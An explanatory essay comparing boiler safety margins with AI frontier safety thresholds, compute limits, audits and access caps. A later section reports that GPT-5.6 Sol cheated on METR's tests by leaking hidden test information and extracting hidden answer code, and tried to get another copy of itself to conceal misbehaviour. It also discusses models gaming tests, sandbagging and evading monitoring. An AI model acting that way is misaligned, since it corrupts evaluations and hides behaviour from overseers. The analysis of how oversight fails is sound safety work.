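| Anthropic, 2023 | 6 times | 4 times | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 6 times | 1.0 |

Under Google DeepMind's schedule, a model that fell just short of the trigger could reach the dangerous level as the next test began. The schedule left no allowance for the time the test took or for an error in judging where the dangerous level was.

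These buffers have the same form as a safety factor, but the developers couldn't calculate the numerator. The Code had a formula for bursting pressure, while Anthropic had no formula for the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic tried to make the tests easier than the dangerous tasks by a margin it hoped corresponded to a sixfold increase in compute. The trigger also wasn't a permanent limit, because training could continue once stronger safeguards were in place.

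Anthropic wrote the policy with advice from ARC Evals, an outside group that tests AI models. Anthropic's only stated reason for choosing a sixfold margin was that it is larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so the number came from the test schedule rather than from evidence about how quickly models become dangerous.

The size of a margin also depends on what it is measured in. Google DeepMind estimated that six times the effective compute corresponds to a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large. ASME's fatigue rules likewise applied a factor of two to stress but twenty to the number of load cycles.

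The buffers covered only a short time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic later used as an example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and the 1.5-fold buffer left at the second test lasts less than ten weeks.

Under Anthropic's policy, if the buffer failed and a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately restrict access to the model's weights and consider deleting them. If a test had triggered too early, Anthropic could write a new one, but had to formally change the policy before resuming training.

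### From a number to an argument

In October 2024, after thirteen months, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would improve a model's results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that specific testing methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. ASME's committee chose a numerical margin even though it also lacked the knowledge to calculate the right one.

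At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February. It introduced Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models' dangers, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, instead of listing the safeguards for each level as the first policy did. Version 3.4, in force since July, has four thresholds.

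| Threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Sabotage | Plausibly use its access and independence to make a later catastrophe much more likely |
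| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

Only the last has a numerical limit. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically faster if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and automated research could plausibly be the main cause. It compares the new rate with both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

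The company states no buffer below this limit, although it says that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible. The limit has also been hard to define. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a steady overall rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The policy also contains a factor of five, but it concerns cost. An automated researcher counts as competitive if it costs no more than five times as much as a human one.

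The promise to pause has changed too. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that crosses the automated-research threshold only if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make the strong argument, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards and that its own are worse. It may pause in other cases but doesn't promise to. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Boiler makers could have made a similar complaint about competitors who used thinner plate, but a state could resolve it by making the Code mandatory for everyone.

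GovAI thought it was better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it wouldn't follow. It thought the success of the change would depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) still has a safety buffer but no longer gives its size. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has an alert threshold below it, which should trigger before a model can reach the critical level between assessments. The alert can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores.

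The company can change the alert in either direction. If AI progress speeds up, the company may lower the threshold or test more often. If a model triggers the alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may reset the alert as part of its response.

Google, for example, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, could help with major cyberattacks by giving it two sets of hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The scores are a poor measure of the distance between that threshold and the critical level, because the older set had become too easy and the newer set was still too hard.

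Two earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had already triggered the same alert. Google confirmed that neither had reached the critical level and said it would continue to use safeguards against cyberattacks. The alert led to more analysis and protection but didn't block a model's release.

The alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons moved. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached it, and Google at first couldn't rule out that the model was at the critical level. Further analysis persuaded the company that it wasn't. Google then revised its framework, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA. (It did no better on a test about solving problems in virology experiments.)

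Google DeepMind says the new framework is better matched to real-world harm. That may be right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. The company also looked at early results from a trial in which novices did practical laboratory tasks. But the change makes it hard for outsiders to use the alert to compare successive models.

Google's own managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* also lets them consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weak protections, Google's model adds less risk, so it may need less protection. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this comparison to avoid a race to the bottom. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the latest version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal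 judgement.

### Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen limits that are easier to check. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the limit or change the limit.

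The EU limit of 10^25 operations of training compute decides which models get closer attention and doesn't cap their size. The law uses compute as a rough substitute for capability and doesn't identify an amount at which models become dangerous, so there is no failure level to compare with the limit. The Code's unexplained 36-inch limit for lap joints was similar. It was easy to check, but how far it was from a dangerous size was unknown.

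California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set its limit ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The two limits were close together in 2024, but computing was getting cheaper. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that training with 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029.

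If the cost fell steadily between those years, it would drop below $100 million after about a year and a half. A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would then escape the bill. By 2029 a developer with $100 million could use:

10^26 × 100 ÷ 31 = about 3.2 × 10^26 operations

The real limit would have more than tripled without any change in the law. The bill allowed a state agency to reset the compute limit starting in 2027, but lowering it wouldn't have helped, because the cost limit would still have excluded the same models.

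Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, for a few tens of millions of dollars and with fewer than 10^26 operations. This early evidence supports the general trend but doesn't establish how much 10^26 operations cost. If the model used a third of that number and cost $30 million, for instance, all 10^26 would have cost about $90 million.

As the price of compute falls, a limit based on compute alone covers more developers, including some with modest budgets. It also lets more capable models stay under the limit, because better methods get more out of each operation. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10^25 today.

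An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute limit. The legislature had removed that clause by the summer of 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. California's SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the limit of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. Its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

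### Treating a threshold as reached

A developer can also allow for uncertainty by applying safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them. Google DeepMind has a formal category for models that it "cannot rule out" having reached a critical level, and it protects them as if they had reached it. California's 1916 draft similarly required a larger safety factor for boilers with missing records.

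At present, this matters most for cyberattacks. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to set the thresholds and to judge whether a model has reached them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

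In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as if each new model could reach High. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it first treated a model as High at launch in February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

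The first Critical classification came about seven months after the first High one. OpenAI had not quantified the gap between the two levels, so nobody could have used the framework to predict how long the move from High to Critical would take.

Anthropic took the same precaution for biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic training make such weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

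Anthropic judged the threshold for new types of weapon differently in June 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes their tests and risks, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. To cross it, a model must do more than help significantly. It must be able to replace specialists of whom there are perhaps only hundreds in the world.

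Anthropic had revised that definition on 26 May, two weeks before the system card came out, to match the threat it was most concerned about. The new wording may well be better, but Anthropic wrote the definition, tested the model and made the judgement itself, whereas a boiler maker had to meet a rule that someone else had written.

### Outside reviewers and auditors

Some outsiders already test models before release. Independent groups used their own methods to test a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind decided that the final version hadn't changed enough to need a full new assessment. The Code, by contrast, required a hydrostatic test of every finished power boiler.

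Anthropic's current policy requires outsiders to review a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. At least one reviewer must see each section of the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

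Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and it doesn't want reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI developers. Hartford lost money when a boiler it insured exploded, while an AI reviewer mainly risks its reputation. An AI reviewer also has less power than a state boiler inspector, who could lower a boiler's pressure or shut it down. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. A separate review checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

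Developers promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding them in the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop instead of seeing only the finished version, much as a steel buyer's inspector could enter the mill while it was making the plate.

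On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

State law is moving towards compulsory audits. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, and Illinois SB 315 provides for them from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. To check whether a model is within a safe limit, the auditor would also need an agreed limit, and developers' policies don't set a common one.

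### What insurers exclude and require

Many insurers have started by limiting their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. An insurer that excludes AI losses saves nothing by preventing them, so it has little reason to inspect its customers' systems.

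The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), arranges audits against it, and offers insurance linked to the results. Like Hartford's inspections, this gives businesses that want insurance a reason to fix defects. But the losses covered are mostly ordinary commercial ones, such as leaked data or an expensive mistake, and are far smaller than the catastrophes that the developers' thresholds are meant to prevent.

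## Whether a crude margin could work for AI

The history of boilers is a good argument for setting rough limits on AI systems now. ASME's committee wrote the Code without a usable theory of cracks, and its successors recommended a remedy for embrittlement before researchers had finished explaining it. If the committee had waited for the theory, American boilers would have had no national code until 1957. On this view, people should set a larger margin when they don't understand a danger.

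A crude margin requires a quantity that makes the system safer whenever someone lowers it, but it doesn't require knowing exactly how far to lower it. Steam pressure worked this way, because lowering it reduced the stress on every seam and crack in the boiler. AI developers could reduce training compute, or hold back models that score above some level on a capability test. Either measure would probably reduce misuse, because a weaker model gives an attacker less help. It is less certain to reduce accidents, because a weaker model makes more mistakes when people rely on it.

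### Whether safety came before understanding

According to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), progress in pressure-vessel safety was largely empirical for many decades, and designers and operators learned from accidents. Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in software safety, draws a less encouraging lesson from the first high-pressure engines. Her essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, which shares its title with the mariners' discussion quoted earlier, is about computers that control dangerous machines. She presented it at a conference in 1992, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted it in 2021.

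James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton ran their engines at only 5 to 15 psi, and Watt opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. After their patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. Watt's campaign and some well-publicised accidents slowed the new engines' adoption in England, and public pressure made their builders add safety valves and fusible plugs, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson argues that this was because engineers didn't fully understand what went on inside a boiler and misjudged both the operating conditions and the people who would look after the engines. In a later paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she adds that accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers understood how boilers generate steam, well after 1850.

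McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, tell a similar story about steamboats. They work for DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. They cite 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Lawmakers made owners and captains responsible, but neither knew how to prevent explosions. According to the paper, losses fell sharply almost a century after the first explosions, once engineers understood what caused them and authorities enforced standards based on calculation.

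Neither account fits the American figures closely. Hartford's yearly counts of explosions did not fall during the 1880s, decades after the advance Leveson describes, although the number of boilers was also growing. McGeorge and Glomsrud give no figures for the later fall.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. In 1914 the factor of five covered gaps in engineers' knowledge of a machine they otherwise understood fairly well. Nobody has an equivalent of the hoop stress formula for predicting what a language model will do. In this respect AI is closer to the steamboats of 1830, which kept exploding despite their safety devices, than to the boilers of 1914.

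Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, respond to the claim that trial and error is enough. Their subject is alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. They accept that the steam engine began with tinkering. But builders pushed engines to more extreme pressures and temperatures, accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and safety came to need a theory of thermodynamics. Nuclear reactors later needed nuclear physics as well. They argue that advanced AI may also push the world into conditions unlike those in its training data.

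The reactor is a better example than the steam engine. The Code's pressure formula uses a balance of forces and a tested strength, with no thermodynamics. But the formula worked over a limited range, which supports their wider point. ASME's 1969 criteria, for example, excluded temperatures at which steel creeps. An AI regulator could likewise forbid uses outside the tested range, if it could identify where that range ends.

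### A load and a strength on one scale

Boilers met five conditions that made a crude margin useful, though they met some only roughly. One was that bursting pressure and working pressure had a common unit, psi, and a gauge showed the fireman how close he was to the limit. The sixfold buffers that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used were measured in effective compute, but they had no known failure level.

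Developers and regulators use limits on compute, capability or safety scores as stand-ins for acceptable safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes these limits as often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context. Connecting a boiler to a different engine doesn't change the strength of its plates, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, the documents it can look up and the tools it can use, so the same model could be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

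A badly chosen stand-in measure can do harm even when developers are alert to the risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were, though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

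Safety factors don't suit ordinary software well either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that hardware engineers measure how often components fail at random, while software engineers use more rigorous construction methods as the risk increases. This makes sense because metal parts wear with use, whereas a programming error causes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur, even if the program is new.

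Standards for cars and aircraft specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. But no such standard exists for the most advanced AI, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out, so developers have to decide for themselves how much rigour is enough.

The nearest thing AI has to a pressure gauge is probably the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) makes clear that the horizon does not measure how long the model runs, so the model may finish those tasks much faster than a person would.

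### Three readings for one model

In June, METR (2026), the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model the group had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

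METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The next table compares the results with an invented danger level of 100 hours. A safety factor of five would limit a model's horizon to 20 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) | Actual factor below 100 hours | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 8.8 | Yes |
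| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 1.4 | No |
| Counted as success | Over 270 | Not given | Below 0.4 | No |

The model passes on one reading and fails on two. On the last reading, it is already well past the danger level. Even the passing result is uncertain, because its range goes up to 40 hours.

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, so a factor of five is too small to cover a disagreement about scoring. A factor of 25 would barely cover it, but it would set the limit at four hours, and the model would fail on every reading. The regulator would then be banning models mainly because the test was bad. That might still be the right decision if the danger were severe enough, but it would mean giving up a lot.

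METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. METR relied instead on other scores that OpenAI gave it and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. This was closer to an inspector's judgement of an old boiler than to a calculation, and some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested.

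Time horizons aren't always this hard to measure. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about 2.2 times the estimate. A safety factor of five would cover that error and leave a factor of about 2.3 for everything else, so it could be useful if the danger level were known.

The danger level is the harder number to find. It also depends on how many attempts people get, because an attacker doesn't need a model that succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing some harmful task and the attacker can try 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

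1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88, or 88 percent

A model can therefore be dangerous on tasks much longer than its time horizon if nobody limits the number of attempts.

### How quickly AI would use up the margin

Suppose a new model sits exactly at the limit, with a horizon one-fifth of the danger level, and that the horizons of the best models double every four months. The time until a model reaches the danger level is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the factor:

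4 × log₂(5) = 4 × 2.32 = 9.3 months

A larger factor adds little time. The next table includes a slower pace for comparison.

| Safety factor | Months left if horizons double every 4 months | Months left if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 25 | 19 | 33 |

In the earlier boiler example, corrosion took about 26 years to use up a factor of five. Unlike a boiler, which weakens with age, a released model keeps roughly the same abilities, and the next model moves closer to danger. If a law limited every model to a 20-hour horizon, the margin would stay at five for as long as developers obeyed it. The nine months would then be the warning time before a developer who ignored the law reached the danger level. Better tools can also raise the horizon of a model already in use, so someone would have to keep testing old models too.

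Rule-writers would have to work much faster than ASME did. Its first committee asked for a revision meeting at least every two years. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold between meetings two years apart. Leveson described the general problem in 2004, writing that a technical discovery took about 30 years to become a product in the early twentieth century but only two or three years by 2004. Engineers no longer had time to learn all of a system's possible behaviour before selling it.

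Rules that aren't updated can also become far too strict. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, some weighing fourteen tons. Lighter and safer motor cars appeared in the 1880s and 1890s, but the four-mile limit lasted until 1896. Anyone who sets a very wide margin for AI out of ignorance should plan how to reduce it, as ASME's later committees did.

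### Samples that represent the product

The steel mill's test strips came from the same plate used to make the boiler, but AI testers have to choose a few thousand questions or tasks to represent whatever millions of users may later ask for.

Two models with the same test results can also work differently inside. Many settings of a model's weights may do equally well on its training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this underspecification. Some of those settings may solve the problem in different ways, and the difference may appear only on inputs unlike the training data.

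They also describe how training could prefer a wrong rule to a right one. Suppose the wrong rule is simple and makes slightly worse predictions, while the right rule is complicated. In an idealised form of learning, each training example counts against the wrong rule by a small amount, d. The complicated rule pays a penalty, c, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, n. Learning favours the wrong rule as long as:

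d × n < c × ln(n)

If d is 0.001 and c is 10 (both invented), the wrong rule stays ahead until about 117,000 examples, after which the right rule wins. Developers don't train models quite this way, so the calculation doesn't predict what a real model will learn. But experiments on small models have found a similar shift from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training.

Boilers didn't fully meet this condition, since the Code's tests on steel couldn't catch embrittlement. An AI developer can make its tests more representative by narrowing what the product does. If a company restricts a model to sorting invoices, it can test the model on thousands of real invoices, but it can't test a general chatbot this way.

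### A test the product cannot respond to

A steel strip breaks at the same stress whether or not it is being tested, but AI models can now sometimes recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

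This doesn't show that the model deliberately lowered its scores, and its cheating raised them if it was counted as success. But a model that can recognise a test could, in principle, behave well during the test and differently afterwards, or fail tasks it is able to do. A safety factor offers little protection against that because it covers measurement errors of limited size, and a model that could control its own score could make the error large enough to pass. With the limit at 20 hours, a model with a true horizon of 100 hours would pass if it failed enough of the longer tasks.

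Good test results are also harder to interpret for AI than for steel. If fewer steel strips fail, the steel is probably better. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, the testers could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection.

Cars have had a related problem. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models while people use them for real work. METR praised OpenAI for doing this inside the company, and for not training the model against its written reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

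Monitoring works only if models don't also learn to evade it. The testers said they couldn't check this in a normal evaluation before release, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Boiler inspectors also needed access, since they had to climb inside a boiler to find corrosion, but their job was simpler because corrosion doesn't change in response to being inspected.

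### Frequent, local failures that teach

Boilers exploded often enough for people to learn from the explosions, most of which killed only a few people nearby. The causes were often ordinary. A boiler at Greenwich exploded in 1803 after the boy who had learned to run the engine left to catch eels and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes this story and says software is still where boilers were before they had safety equipment.

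AI systems also fail every day, by inventing facts or breaking working code, and developers can learn a lot from these failures. But the developers' thresholds mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened, such as an engineered epidemic, and it would be unacceptable to let many of these happen in order to learn from them. Leveson argues that as technology becomes able to harm more people at once, engineers have to put more effort into preventing the first accident.

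A flaw in software, including an AI model, is also present in every copy, whereas a bad steel plate ends up in only one boiler. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a popular security program that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

The best reply is that people can learn from near misses. Hartford's inspectors recorded thousands of dangerous defects in boilers that had not exploded. Kroll and colleagues recommend that AI organisations treat small irregularities as information about the whole system. Aviation and medicine already have schemes that protect people who report mistakes. A similar scheme for AI could collect reports of models getting round restrictions, for example, or of safeguards that failed without causing harm, and it would not require a theory of how models work.

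Learning from near misses requires some idea of which ones matter. A crack along a boiler's seam can grow until the boiler explodes, so finding cracks and retiring those boilers prevents explosions. Cheating on a coding test may be an early stage of something worse, or it may only show that the test was easy to exploit. A record of AI incidents would therefore probably be a weaker guide than Hartford's list of defects, but much better than no record.

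### An inspector who can forbid use

Unlike a state boiler inspector, METR can't forbid anyone to use what it tests. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

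Kroll and colleagues see the same weakness inside AI companies, where the staff who review safety lack the power to veto a release. They reject the idea that AI is so unusual that safety engineers must start from nothing. They say many disasters involved known hazards that people didn't act on because of money, deadlines or hierarchy. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for instance, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. Better theory would have helped only if those engineers could also have stopped the launch.

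Large internet companies use a crude limit with real consequences. Engineers decide in advance how much of the time a service may be down, and call this its error budget. If a service must work 99.9 percent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the engineers can delay new features until the service is more reliable. Executives can often overrule them, but only through a process that the company has deliberately made difficult.

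A company can set the target without a theory of why computers fail, and can change it with experience. But the target protects availability, which the company already values because it loses customers when the service is down. Kroll and colleagues think that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the limit has to come from outside the company, for example from regulation.

The steamboat laws show how that regulation could be written badly, and critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, could reasonably say it had similar flaws. The 1838 act set no technical standard. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and people who knew enough about steamboats to inspect them often had a financial interest in building them. SB 1047 likewise left many technical details for officials to fill in later. It required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, but it didn't require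 the government to decide that the model was safe.

Leaving the details to officials worked for boilers in California, though, because the state's commission could adopt ASME's Code. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had no similar code to adopt. An AI agency created today would be in much the same position, so it would probably have to write a standard before it could enforce one.

### Limits on access and permissions

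A regulator or a company can limit what a model is allowed to do even when nobody can measure its capabilities. It can count and cap the people who have access, the copies running at once, the systems the model may change and the money it may spend. These caps limit the load, as lowering the steam pressure did for an old boiler shell of unknown strength.

For some harms, this gives a true safety factor. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills and could survive losing $100,000 to bad payments. With a factor of five, the bank lets the agent spend $20,000 before a person checks the payments, so the company loses $20,000 if every payment is wrong. The load and the danger level are both in dollars, and the result doesn't depend on how capable the model is or whether it recognised its tests. But if the company runs 50 agents with separate limits, it could lose $1 million, so the limit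 has to cover all of them together.

Physical systems can have similar limits. McGeorge and Glomsrud worked on a self-steering ferry that has to keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles. Anyone can measure that distance in metres without understanding the software. But the ferry can keep its distance only if another part of the system reports where the obstacles are, so engineers have to check separately that it does.

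Limits on permissions must also be beyond the model's control. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated partly by obtaining information its testers had tried to hide, and a spending limit gives no protection if the model can edit it. The Code banned shut-off valves between a boiler and its safety valve for the same reason.

Adding safeguards doesn't always add safety, either. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions. Thicker boiler plate cost more, but it didn't add a new source of failure like this.

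Access limits work best when harm adds up in countable amounts. They work less well for dangerous information, because a single answer could be enough to help someone make a weapon. They also fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then run a copy without the developer's limits. In these cases, developers still need to know what a model can do before they release it.
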